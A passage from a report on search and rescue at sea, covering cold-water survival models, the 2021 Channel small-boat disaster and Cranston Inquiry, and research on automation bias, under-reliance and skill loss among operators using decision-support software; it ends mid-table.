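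Over the next half hour, the nerves and muscles of the limbs cool, and the person loses grip strength and the ability to coordinate swimming strokes. In water at 13°C, this can happen in as little as 20 minutes. They may then be unable to hold a lifebuoy or climb into an uncrewed boat, even though their core is still warm.

Hypothermia, a core temperature below 35°C, takes at least 30 minutes to develop in an adult. The person can lose consciousness as their core cools towards 33 to 30°C. A good lifejacket may then keep their face clear of the water, but without one they drown well before the cold would have stopped their heart. Swimming makes the body cool faster because it sends warm blood into the limbs and stirs the cold water around the body.

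### How survival models work

Search organisations long estimated, from research done after the Second World War, that half of people would die within about one hour in water at 5°C, two hours at 10°C and six hours at 15°C. Planners multiplied these times by between two and six to decide how long to search.

The IAMSAR survival curve is instead based on the longest known survivals. Turner and colleagues describe how the U.S. Coast Guard derived a limit of this kind. Researchers picked 13 of the longest survivals, at temperatures from 2 to 27.8°C, from 501 cases of people who survived in the water. They dropped one case because the two boys had not been immersed. They then fitted a curve to the other 12 and added a safety margin, because the survivors were still alive when rescued and could have lasted longer.

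upper limit in hours = 5.75 × exp(0.1 × sea temperature in °C)

The formula gives a limit of about 16 hours at 10°C and 21 hours at 13°C. The only survivor known to have exceeded the limit is Rob Hewitt, a trained diver who wore a full wetsuit with hood and gloves. He lasted 75 hours in water at 16°C, where the formula gives 28 hours. Water temperature is the only input, so the limit is the same for a child in a T-shirt and a fisherman in a survival suit.

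Other models calculate how fast a particular person's body cools. The Cold Exposure Survival Model, developed in Canada, treats the torso as a cylinder surrounded by layers of muscle, fat and clothing. In 2009, the U.S. Coast Guard was using a version that could not predict survival times beyond 36 hours, so it was useless to command centres in warm regions.

The Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA) is more detailed. Xu, Amin and Santee present it in *Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA)* as a way to predict survival through both hypothermia and dehydration, in air or water. The U.S. Army's environmental medicine institute developed it, and the U.S. Coast Guard was using it by 2023, according to *Validation of a human thermoregulatory model during prolonged immersion in warm water* by Castellani, Rioux and colleagues.

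In the version that Turner and colleagues examined, the planner entered:

- the air and water temperatures, humidity and wind speed
- the person's sex, height, weight and body fat
- their clothing and how much of their body was under water

The program divides the body into six cylinders: the head, torso, upper and lower arms, and upper and lower legs. Each has a core surrounded by muscle, fat, skin and any clothing. To predict how the core temperature changes, the program calculates the heat the body produces through metabolism and shivering, the heat it loses to its surroundings, and the heat that blood carries between the parts.

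PSDA's survival estimates depended on the limits its designers set. It ended "functional time", the period in which people can still help themselves, at a core temperature of 34°C, and survival time at 30°C. For dehydration, the limit was a loss of 20 per cent of body weight. The program also capped its estimates at 120 hours for people in the water and 240 hours for dehydration.

A panel of physiologists could not agree on a fatal core temperature for the new tool, and the medical literature contained values from 15.7 to 32°C. When the project team ran PSDA with 25°C instead of 28°C, predicted survival times changed by 3.5 to more than 14 hours, depending on the person's sex and clothing. A coordinator who sees only the final number would not know that it depends on this choice.

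PSDA also assumed that the person was floating, so it might predict many hours of survival for the deckhand, who has no lifejacket and could drown within an hour. Its functional time, the time until the person's core cools to 34°C, can also be too long, because their hands can stop working long before that.

Real cases offer only a limited check on these models. Researchers at the University of Portsmouth fitted a statistical model to 1,593 British immersion incidents, but restricted it to periods under 14 hours in water below 14°C because they had too few cases beyond those limits. Castellani and colleagues tested PSDA's underlying body model during long immersions in warm water, but experiments on volunteers cannot measure when cooling kills. Estimates of when people die therefore depend on accident data, and rescuers seldom know exactly when someone who drowned at sea died.

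### Why the upper limit is not a time of death

The Channel case shows how far apart these survival estimates can be. The water was 13°C. Tipton told the Cranston Inquiry that the IAMSAR curve gave an upper limit of about 20 hours. The Canadian model gave a median of 10.9 hours for a rested man in a light sea, with a range of 6.1 to 19.4. Tipton's own estimate for the people aboard was 2.9 to 5.3 hours for men and 3.1 to 6.6 for women.

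Tipton chose the lower figures because many of the passengers were tired, hungry and cold before they set out. The models were also based on Western populations with more body fat, which insulates. Two of the passengers nevertheless survived for about ten hours. He thought this was at the limit of what was possible, but a search that ended at the top of his range would have abandoned them both.

Between half and two-thirds of the people had died by dawn, after about four hours in the water, and Tipton saw this as some confirmation of his estimates. It is a weak test, because he made the estimates afterwards and accounts differ on how many people were still alive at dawn.

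An upper limit is therefore useful for deciding when rescuers can stop looking for someone alive. It cannot show when that person died, which may have been within the first minute. The coordinator has to count from the latest time the person could have entered the water. If the sea is at 10°C and the deckhand fell in at midnight, when his crewmate last saw him, the limit expires at about 3:40 p.m. If he fell in just before the skipper raised the alarm at 2 a.m., it expires at about 5:40 p.m.

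U.S. command centres added large margins, typically searching for one and a half to two times as long as the Canadian model predicted. The staff had reason to be cautious, though this may look like under-reliance. The program gave them a single number, while they wanted a range that covered different assumptions about clothing and flotation. Adding the same margin to the IAMSAR curve would make less sense, since the curve already describes exceptional survivors and includes a margin.

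The Coast Guard's researchers hoped a better tool would end this practice. Their proposed display showed survival curves for several scenarios, but the project's sponsor wanted the percentages replaced with ratings from "Good" to "Unlikely/Deceased". Families might find ratings easier to understand, but a coordinator cannot multiply a rating such as "Poor" by a probability of success. Staff also insisted that the tool should "support and not dominate" their decision.

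### The Channel, 24 November 2021

In the Channel, HM Coastguard ended the search without considering survival times at all, because staff believed that they had already rescued everyone.

The boat left the French coast shortly after 10 p.m. on 23 November and began to flood about three hours later, according to The National's *Failures, mistakes and staffing cuts that led to deadliest English Channel crossing* (2026). At least 33 people were aboard. HM Coastguard named the incident Charlie.

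HM Coastguard had no ready plan to replace the cancelled surveillance flight, so the short-staffed coordinator at Dover depended on calls from the boat. He took Charlie's first call at 01:48, thought it might be a real emergency, and broadcast a Mayday relay at 02:27.

Later calls from the boat were treated less urgently. Dover used a mobile phone to exchange WhatsApp messages with people on small boats, but the phone was not part of the centre's main systems and HM Coastguard had never assessed the risks of using it. Staff overlooked the position that the passengers had sent to the phone and left incoming calls unanswered. Somebody answered one call, apparently against a spoken instruction, but there is no recording of the call.

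The last call from Charlie probably ended at 03:17. According to The National, everyone entered the water between the end of that call and 03:33, when HM Coastguard sent a WhatsApp message that never arrived. The Border Force cutter *Valiant* reached the Mayday position at about 03:24, when Tipton believes most of the people were still alive.

The crews of the helicopter R163 and the *Valiant* did not know that people might be in the water. R163 had no formal search plan and its search legs were 0.7 nautical miles apart, so it had little chance of finding a swimmer in such poor visibility. HM Coastguard ended the Mayday relay before the *Valiant* had come alongside any boat.

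The *Valiant* took people off three boats that night, none of which matched the description of Charlie. The coordinator decided the second was Charlie but did not write this down or tell his colleagues. Nobody corrected the incident records, which listed the first boat as Charlie even though the coordinator had identified it as a different incident, Lima.

The *Valiant* stopped searching at 06:46. The day watch took over a case that everyone believed was resolved, and later closed it. At 12:57, HM Coastguard learned that a fishing vessel had found bodies in French waters. By then, the Coastguard had made no attempt for more than six hours to find the people still in the water. Two people survived. Searchers recovered 27 bodies, and at least four other people remain missing.

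If staff had known that the people from Charlie were missing, they would have continued the search for at least the rest of 24 November under HM Coastguard's survival limit. The Cranston Inquiry concluded that an adequate search that day would have saved more lives. R163 had no difficulty finding bodies from the air that afternoon.

The inquiry attributed this failure to too few staff, poor supervision, missing information and a widespread belief that callers exaggerated. Over-reliance on automation was not the cause. No program indicated to the coordinator that Charlie was safe or recommended that he stop searching. The day watch did rely on incorrect computer records, but people had made those entries.

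### Would better software have exposed the error?

A search planning program might have shown clearly how weak the helicopter's search was. For evenly spaced legs, coverage is the sweep width divided by the distance between the legs. Even with the Canadian manual's sweep width of 0.1 nautical miles for a person in the water, which is generous for that night, the coverage is 0.14 and the probability of detection is 0.13. A coordinator who saw that probability would have had little reason to treat finding nobody as evidence that nobody was in the water.

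Software that matched incidents might have helped even more, by comparing the number of people, phone numbers and reported positions from Charlie's calls with those of each boat the *Valiant* reached. None of the three would have matched, so the case would have stayed open.

But the coordinator would have had to enter a search object into the planning program, and by then he no longer believed that the boat was sinking. He would probably have entered an intact small boat. With the sweep width of 0.5 nautical miles from the earlier example, the program would have calculated a detection probability of 0.51 instead of 0.13, and the calculation would have seemed to support his false belief.

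Staff at Dover probably would not have had time to enter the data either. The inquiry found that overloaded staff routinely recorded information about small boats late or not at all. Search planning software was available to HM Coastguard, whose *Small Boat Review* later included search plans from a program called SARIS, but nobody made such a plan on the night.

Matching incidents is difficult even with complete records. Staff opened a new incident for every call, so several passengers calling from one boat could create several incidents with conflicting details. According to HM Coastguard, the location data that normally accompany an emergency call were often unavailable, and many phones had no data connection. A matching program, like the coordinator, would have to determine whether two differing accounts described the same boat.

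A program that matches reports of boats in distress would do more harm by treating two boats as one than by treating one boat as two. If it counts one boat twice, a crew may waste hours looking for people who are already safe, but if it merges two boats, the rescue of the first can end the search for the second. Two boats that left neighbouring beaches an hour apart, each with about 30 people aboard, could easily look like duplicates. The program should therefore keep doubtful cases separate, even though this leaves staff with more incidents to manage.

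Planning software alone would probably have repeated the error, because its most important input was the mistaken belief. A matching tool had a better chance of exposing the error, provided it took phone numbers and positions directly from the calls and kept Charlie open until somebody explained the mismatch. A paper checklist could have done the same if anyone had been free to use it. The suspension procedure, which dated from six weeks before the disaster, required a review of the information's accuracy but did not specifically require a check that the people rescued were the people who had called.

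### What HM Coastguard has changed

The Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), the government's interim response published in July, accepts 15 of the inquiry's 18 recommendations in full. The other three, on legislation, independent oversight and control of the rescue vessels, await a wider review of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

| Subject | In place | Planned or under study |
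|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 24 more people at Dover, all in post by May 2022; two team leaders on every watch, one of them dedicated to small boats | Continuing reviews of staffing |
| Drones | Drones dedicated to small boats, with live video | No specific addition |
| Caller location | ICU-Hub, since February 2022, which provides positions, video and translated messages | No specific addition |
| Duplicate incidents | A unique identifier for each caller, which staff match to a boat when they rescue it | A search for suitable technology through a programme launched in October 2025; discussions with academics |
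| Survival model | The existing IAMSAR method | A U.S.-led PSDA project that may lead to new international guidance |

Most of the completed work was finished well before the inquiry reported. The extra staff address the inquiry's central finding most directly, because a coordinator with fewer incidents has more time to read messages and question a doubtful match. Since January 2024, HM Coastguard has not had to split the management of small-boat incidents between centres. This is a sign of capacity, but it does not show how often staff still lose track of a boat.

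ICU-Hub gives staff a better way to locate callers than the separate mobile phone did, but it still requires a working phone with a data connection, and someone has to notice the position when it arrives. Drone video could show a coordinator that a boat is sinking even if he doubts the caller, but bad weather may ground drones, as it grounded the surveillance aircraft in 2021.

HM Coastguard decided to keep its survival model because the model follows IAMSAR guidance. Following the guidance does not show that the model is accurate. Tipton thinks planners can estimate survival time better than the curve does when they know more than the water temperature. A cautious limit is still a sensible basis for ending a search, because it errs towards continuing. It is less helpful at the start, when a coordinator needs to know which people have the least time left. HM Coastguard has worked with the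 U.S. Coast Guard on the PSDA project since 2022 and has shared its data on British immersion cases.

The largest gap is in matching duplicate incidents. The inquiry wanted HM Coastguard to invest in technology for this "at pace", but five months later the Department for Transport could describe only an opportunity to test the market. The caller identifiers do address the mistake made with Charlie, because if staff cannot match one to a rescued boat, they know that people may still be at sea. But a watchkeeper still has to decide whether two callers are on the same boat.

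## Why operators follow wrong advice or ignore right advice

If HM Coastguard finds software that can match duplicate incidents, a watchkeeper at Dover may one day see an alert that two callers are probably on the same boat. The watchkeeper could accept a false match or reject a true one.

Researchers have studied both mistakes for decades, mainly in cockpits, hospitals and ambulance control rooms. In experiments, people often follow deliberately wrong advice even when they have evidence against it in front of them. In real ambulance control rooms, dispatchers have not acted on some correct alerts and have used software less as cases became more complicated.

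### How people come to accept wrong advice

People tend to check less when a machine is checking too. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka divides automation bias into omission errors (missing what the aid did not report) and commission errors (following its wrong advice).

Checking less is often sensible, since a coordinator who recalculated every drift forecast by hand would have no time for other work. But coordinators cannot know in advance which forecasts are wrong, so they check those less too.

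In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that operators monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Operators with nothing else to do usually monitor it fairly well. For the overloaded coordinator at Dover in 2021, a program that seemed to be working would have been the easiest thing to leave unchecked.

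People may also defer to a computer because they think it knows more than they do or feel that it shares the responsibility. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) compares this to people making less effort in a group than alone. An employer can strengthen the habit. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, one dispatcher described being told that staff who follow the dispatch protocol are "within acceptable limits", so that the protocol becomes "your lifeline". The protocol is a set of questions and rules, not an automated adviser, but software that recommends an action could offer the same protection. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can point to it afterwards, but has to defend a decision to override it alone.

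Finally, an operator who has accepted the advice may interpret later evidence to fit it. If the drift program puts a raft to the north, the operator may mistake a faint radar echo there for the raft. Unlike an operator who never checked, this one has looked at the evidence but misread it. Skitka designed three of the five experiments partly to distinguish these two errors, because they call for different remedies. Putting the evidence on the main screen helps an operator who did not look at it, but may do little for one who has already decided what it means.

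### An experiment with an unreliable aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

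Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Across the 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of error and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The table gives the averages from Skitka's report.

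| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made the students more accurate overall but much less accurate on the events it missed. Which effect matters more depends on what the aid misses. An aid that finds many more fishing boats but causes the crew to overlook one swimmer could improve overall accuracy and still lead to a death.

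The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated how many events it announced. On average, they thought it announced 81 per cent, when it announced 94 per cent. Simple overconfidence therefore does not explain the errors. Evidently, people can distrust a system in general and still fail to check it when it is wrong.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect) and more commission errors (0.66). These figures come from 39 students who answered the questions after the flights, so some may have blamed the aid for mistakes they had already noticed.

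The aid also did not free the students to do other things better. Students who had the aid followed the target no more accurately than those without it, and found the work just as difficult. Services often justify decision support by saying it leaves staff more time to think, and they need separate evidence for that benefit.

A rescue coordinator has more training than these students and far more at stake, but has no gauge that is known to be always right. If a witness's account contradicts the drift program, either may be wrong, so the program's errors are harder to spot than errors were in the simulator.

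Skitka's next experiment gives little support for relying on a colleague as a safeguard. In it, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. The second student had arithmetic problems to solve while monitoring, much as a second watchkeeper may have their own incidents to handle.

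### Pilots, radiologists and doctors

Professionals make the same errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running, according to Aviation Today.

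In a 1998 account of research on such pilots, Mosier and colleagues also reported that pilots tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not appeared. This is a problem for anyone investigating a failed rescue, because a coordinator who did not check the wind data may honestly report having checked it, as they normally would.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice in a German experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. The 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. The most experienced may have done better because they formed a firm opinion before considering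 the suggestion.

In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training on AI. They could choose whether to consult a chatbot's answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six answers. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received unaltered answers. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

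The researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves, so using a newer chatbot, which would make fewer mistakes, would not have changed what the doctors read. The trial compares bad advice with good advice and has no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better by themselves.

These results agree with the wider review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. But in all of these experiments, the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. A coastguard therefore cannot estimate from the size of the effect alone how often its own staff will accept a bad search plan, because that also depends on how often the software produces one and how easily the staff can recognise it.

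### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In 1995, a GPS failure on the cruise ship Royal Majesty went unnoticed at sea. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June with about 1,500 people aboard. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these positions as though they still came from satellites.

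The next evening, about 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

The officers had plotted the ship's position regularly throughout the voyage, but they took every position from the same receiver. They could have checked these positions against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on the bridge that was working properly. The receiver indicated its change of mode only with a few small letters on its display and a brief series of beeps when it lost the signal.

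An automatic comparison also failed to catch the error. The bridge system was supposed to raise an alarm if the GPS position differed too much from its own dead reckoning, but once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, the two wrong positions agreed. SAROPS and the Norwegian model could agree on a wrong forecast in the same way.

As the ship approached the coast, the officers interpreted new evidence to fit where they already believed it was. The chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected a buoy and assumed it was that buoy, but it was a different one marking a wreck. The second officer told the captain he had seen the next buoy even though he had not. Lookouts later reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead, but the ship did not change course in time.

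The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training and shortcomings in the bridge system's design. Falsely reporting a buoy was also bad watchkeeping, which can happen on a ship with no autopilot. Still, the receiver gave the officers a precise position at every check, which made it easy to treat the missing buoy as a minor puzzle rather than a warning.

The officers of the Royal Majesty learned of their error when the ship ran aground. A crew searching the wrong area sees only empty water, as it usually would in the right area, so it cannot tell from the view that it is in the wrong place.

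### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The opposite problem appears in a trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where software analyzes emergency calls and estimates, second by second, how likely it is that the patient's heart has stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen et al., 2021) tested whether the software's alerts helped the dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics.

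Over 16 months, the researchers randomly divided 5,242 calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest. For about half, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while for the rest the computer recorded the alert without showing it. They then excluded most of these calls, mainly because a national registry did not confirm a cardiac arrest, and compared the remaining 654.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
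|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests that the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

No difference between the groups was statistically significant. A simple calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 7, so the trial does not rule out a useful improvement.

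Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers. But more than four in five of its alerts in the randomised calls were false. Its alerts were right 18 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for dispatchers' own suspicions of an arrest.

Dispatchers who seemed to ignore an alert may have already recognised the arrest. The group that saw no alerts recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, so in about nine calls out of ten an alert could only have saved time, and alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a 10-point difference, which was impossible to achieve in the calls they ended up comparing.

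The dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests, compared with about 30 if they had missed them at the same rate as the other group. The alerts may account for the difference of about eight, or it may be chance. In the 22 missed cases, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen, which is by definition under-reliance.

The timing also suggests that many dispatchers had not yet recognised the arrest when the alert appeared. Dispatchers who were shown the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden. Many apparently carried on with their own questions until they reached a conclusion.

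The dispatchers may have had a reason to doubt the alerts. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies and found that breathing was the most frequently described obstacle to recognising an arrest. A patient whose heart has stopped may go on gasping, and callers describe this as snoring or weak breathing. A dispatcher who has just heard that the patient is breathing seems to have good evidence that the alert is wrong. The trial did not test this explanation.

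Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because so many alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7 per cent in ambulances dispatched and about 28 for each additional arrest. A service might well accept the extra dispatches for a better chance of saving a life, but an individual dispatcher who sees one false alert after another has little reason to make that calculation.

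The trial could not detect some of the errors seen in the cockpit experiments. It included only calls in which the software suspected an arrest, so it could not show whether dispatchers became less careful when the software gave no alert. The main analysis also left out false alerts, so it missed any cases in which a dispatcher believed one. Dispatchers worked in both groups and could have learned from the alerts they saw, which would have made the groups more alike.

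Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial on recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The main test of whether such alerts work in practice therefore comes from a single service, whose experienced staff already recognised a high proportion of cardiac arrests.

### Turning to the software when the case is easy

Dispatchers also have to choose which ambulance to send. *Structured and Standardized Emergency Call Systems from an Automation Research Perspective*, by Franke, Elsenbast and Mentler, explains that the software typically suggests one, often the closest, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects the suggestion. A search mission coordinator makes a similar choice between a nearby lifeboat and a faster one farther away.

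*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that ambulance dispatchers used an automatic vehicle assignment system less as events became more complex. Helping with complex events is a major reason for buying such systems, so the dispatchers were choosing vehicles manually more often when the software was supposed to be most valuable.

The dispatchers may have been right to reject the software's choice. The nearest ambulance is usually the right choice for a single patient in an ordinary street. In a crash with several casualties and a blocked road, the dispatcher may have information that the software lacks, such as which crew has just had a difficult call. To identify under-reliance, researchers would need to know whether the software's choice would have been better in the events where dispatchers rejected it, and a lower rate of use does not show this.

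If dispatchers use software for easy events and handle hard ones manually, response times will look better with the software even if it contributes nothing. A service evaluating the software could then wrongly credit it for the difference. A coastguard could make the same mistake when comparing searches planned with and without a new program.

There are other signs that advice helps least in hard cases. Holmström, Blomberg and colleagues (2025), in *Difficult calls to emergency medical dispatch centres*, note that decision support may be of limited help in the calls dispatchers find most difficult. Their study describes what makes calls difficult in Sweden and does not test decision support software.

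The timing of advice also matters. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of a two-person team that monitors nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day in Wales and sends specialist crews to an average of 15 incidents. The two colleagues mostly talked to each other, often to volunteer an update, so an alert has to compete with this conversation for their attention. The researchers identified three main decisions in the work and judged the earliest to be the most promising place for unobtrusive help from an algorithm, but they have not yet tested one there.

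### How much the human adds

An operator and a machine do better together if the operator corrects bad advice more often than they wrongly override good advice. For example, if a program's advice is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who corrects half of its errors fixes the advice in 5 per cent of all cases.

joint accuracy = advice right × (1 − good advice overridden) + advice wrong × errors caught

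| What the operator does | Good advice kept | Bad advice corrected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Catches half of the errors, overrides 10% of good advice | 81% | 5% | 86% |
| Catches half of the errors, overrides 2% of good advice | 88% | 5% | 93% |

The operators in the second and third rows spot errors equally well, but the one in the second does more harm than good. Operators break even when they wrongly override about 5.6 per cent of good advice, or one piece in 18.

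This standard becomes harder to meet as the program improves. If the program's advice is right 99 per cent of the time and an operator catches half of its errors, the pair does worse than the program alone once the operator wrongly overrides more than about one in 200 pieces of good advice. A coordinator who was right to intervene often with an earlier program could therefore, by working the same way with a better one, make decisions that are less accurate than the program's own advice.

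The students in the 1999 experiment came close to the break-even point. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. The students responded wrongly, or not at all, to about 5 of those 88, and responded correctly to between 5 and 6 of the 12 on which the aid failed. Their total of 88.7 correct responses was less than one better than they would have achieved by following the aid every time. Some of the lost responses may have come from students pressing the button too slowly, not from deliberate overrides.

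Accuracy is a poor guide, however, when one type of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the matching program at Dover proposes 1,000 matches, of which 900 are true. A watchkeeper who accepts them all is right 90 per cent of the time but wrongly merges 100 pairs of boats. The operator in the table's second row is right only 86 per cent of the time and leaves 90 duplicate cases open, but wrongly merges only 50 pairs.

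If one wrong merger does more harm than about two unnecessary open cases, the less accurate watchkeeper is the better choice. A wrong merger probably does far more harm than that, so telling staff to maximise agreement with the software, or even the number of correct decisions, would encourage the more harmful error.

The same reasoning applies to the Copenhagen alerts. A dispatcher who followed every alert would be wrong on more than four in five of those calls, but would also find cardiac arrests that colleagues missed.

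### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A related dispute is over how much of the work to automate. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. In their scheme, the degree rises when a machine does more of a task or moves from an earlier function, such as analysing information, to a later one, such as choosing an action.

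With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and found the work less demanding. They performed worse when the automation failed, and their awareness of the situation tended to decline. The most important boundary was between software that analyses information and software that recommends or chooses an action. On this view, a program that proposes search rectangles is riskier than one that shows only a probability map, because a planner who starts from the map still has to decide where to send the aircraft.

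Automation that causes greater losses when it fails can still be worth using if failures are rare. Suppose that a program raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points in 99 searches and lowers it by 50 points in the hundredth. If each search is for one person, the program saves about two people and loses half a person, on average, over the 100 searches. The result would be different if failures came in groups, as they might when a storm makes the wind forecast wrong and several boats get into trouble on the same night.

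Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this trade-off exists in complex workplaces. In a 2020 paper, they reported that the expected pattern did not appear when they tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control room simulator. Professional operators have colleagues, written procedures and many independent instruments, so if one system fails, they may notice through another. A student in a laboratory often has only a few displays and no experience of how the equipment normally behaves.

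Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the study had not properly tested the effect. Studies in realistic simulators also tend to include only a few crews, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. The failure to find the trade-off in one control room is therefore weaker evidence against it than it may seem, but it does show that nobody should assume the laboratory figures hold for professionals.

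A rescue coordination centre could resemble either setting. A centre with a full watch, a supervisor and regular reports from the scene has much in common with the nuclear control room. The Dover coordinator in 2021 was more like a student alone with a joystick, a few gauges and an aid that might be wrong. The number of people on duty may matter as much as the degree of automation, and a centre that buys software to reduce its staff would change both.

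### The missing evidence on rescue coordinators

None of these experiments measured automation bias in rescue coordinators. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) is closer in subject. It mostly used simulators to study 65 ships' officers and 16 vessel traffic operators, who monitor shipping from shore. It focused mainly on how they expected decision support to affect their work, and it cannot show how often a rescue coordinator would approve a bad search plan.

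Emergency medical dispatchers do work that is more like a coordinator's, but Franke and colleagues argue that even in that field, designers have paid too little attention to automation research from other fields. The American command centres that searched well beyond the predicted survival time already doubted their model, so their caution does not show how they would treat a program they trusted.

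Coordinators also get less feedback than most of the people in these studies. An ambulance crew can often tell a dispatcher within minutes whether the patient's heart had stopped. A coordinator whose search fails may never learn whether the drift forecast was wrong, the search crew overlooked the person or the person had already sunk. The coordinator's trust in the program can therefore stay the same whether a forecast was good or bad.

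A direct test would not be difficult to design. Coordinators could review invented cases in a simulator, some with sound search plans and others with the wrong search object or an outdated wind forecast. A comparison group would plan the same searches without any proposal from the software. The researchers would count the bad plans each coordinator approved and the good plans they rejected, since either count alone could make a careless or obstinate coordinator look competent. The U.S. Coast Guard already requires its planners to complete drift exercises, which could supply the cases and the participants.

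## Loss of skill when automation does the work

A coordinator can reject a bad search plan only if they can tell that it is bad. If the planning software places a missing deckhand much farther downwind than he could have drifted, an officer who has plotted drift by hand may notice the error at once, but one who has only filled in the program's forms may not. If the software fails completely, someone has to plan the search with a chart and a calculator while the deckhand is still drifting.

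Automation can make people worse at such work in three ways. An expert's skill can fade because a machine now does the task. A novice who trains with the machine from the start may never acquire the skill. And people who still have the skill may use it less while the aid is available, as did the volunteers who looked at less of an image when software marked possible targets.

A poor score on a single test could have any of three causes, each with a different remedy. Practice can restore a faded skill, a novice needs to be taught, and a lookout who has started waiting for alerts needs to change that habit.

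### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes the best-known argument about fading skills. It mainly concerns industrial plants where a person watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge explains that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator's manual skill then deteriorates without use. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results.

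When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running, even though their skill has declined. If the plant responds strangely, a rusty operator may not know whether it has another fault or they have handled it badly. They also need time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

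More reliable software gives planners even less practice at working by hand. Suppose eight planners share 100 searches a year, and the software fails in one search in 100. Each planner has to work by hand about once every eight years. If a better version fails in one search in 1,000, that becomes once every 80 years on average, so most planners would never work by hand in a real search. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

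She also reports a concern that the operators of her time were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have. But the paper is an argument based on earlier studies and does not measure how quickly any skill fades. Its argument is also about operators who once controlled the plant every day. A planner at a quiet rescue station may have planned only a few searches a year even before computers, so some of their rustiness would not be caused by automation.

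### The skills at risk in sea rescue

Automation affects some sea rescue skills more than others. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the nature of the work, because the number of cases varies widely between stations.

| Skill | What automation can remove | Practice from real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a search by hand | Plotting drift, looking up leeway and sweep width, calculating coverage | Almost none if software plans every search |
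| Scanning the sea | Some of the watching, if lookouts wait for alerts | Every search, but lookouts rarely see a person and seldom learn whom they missed |
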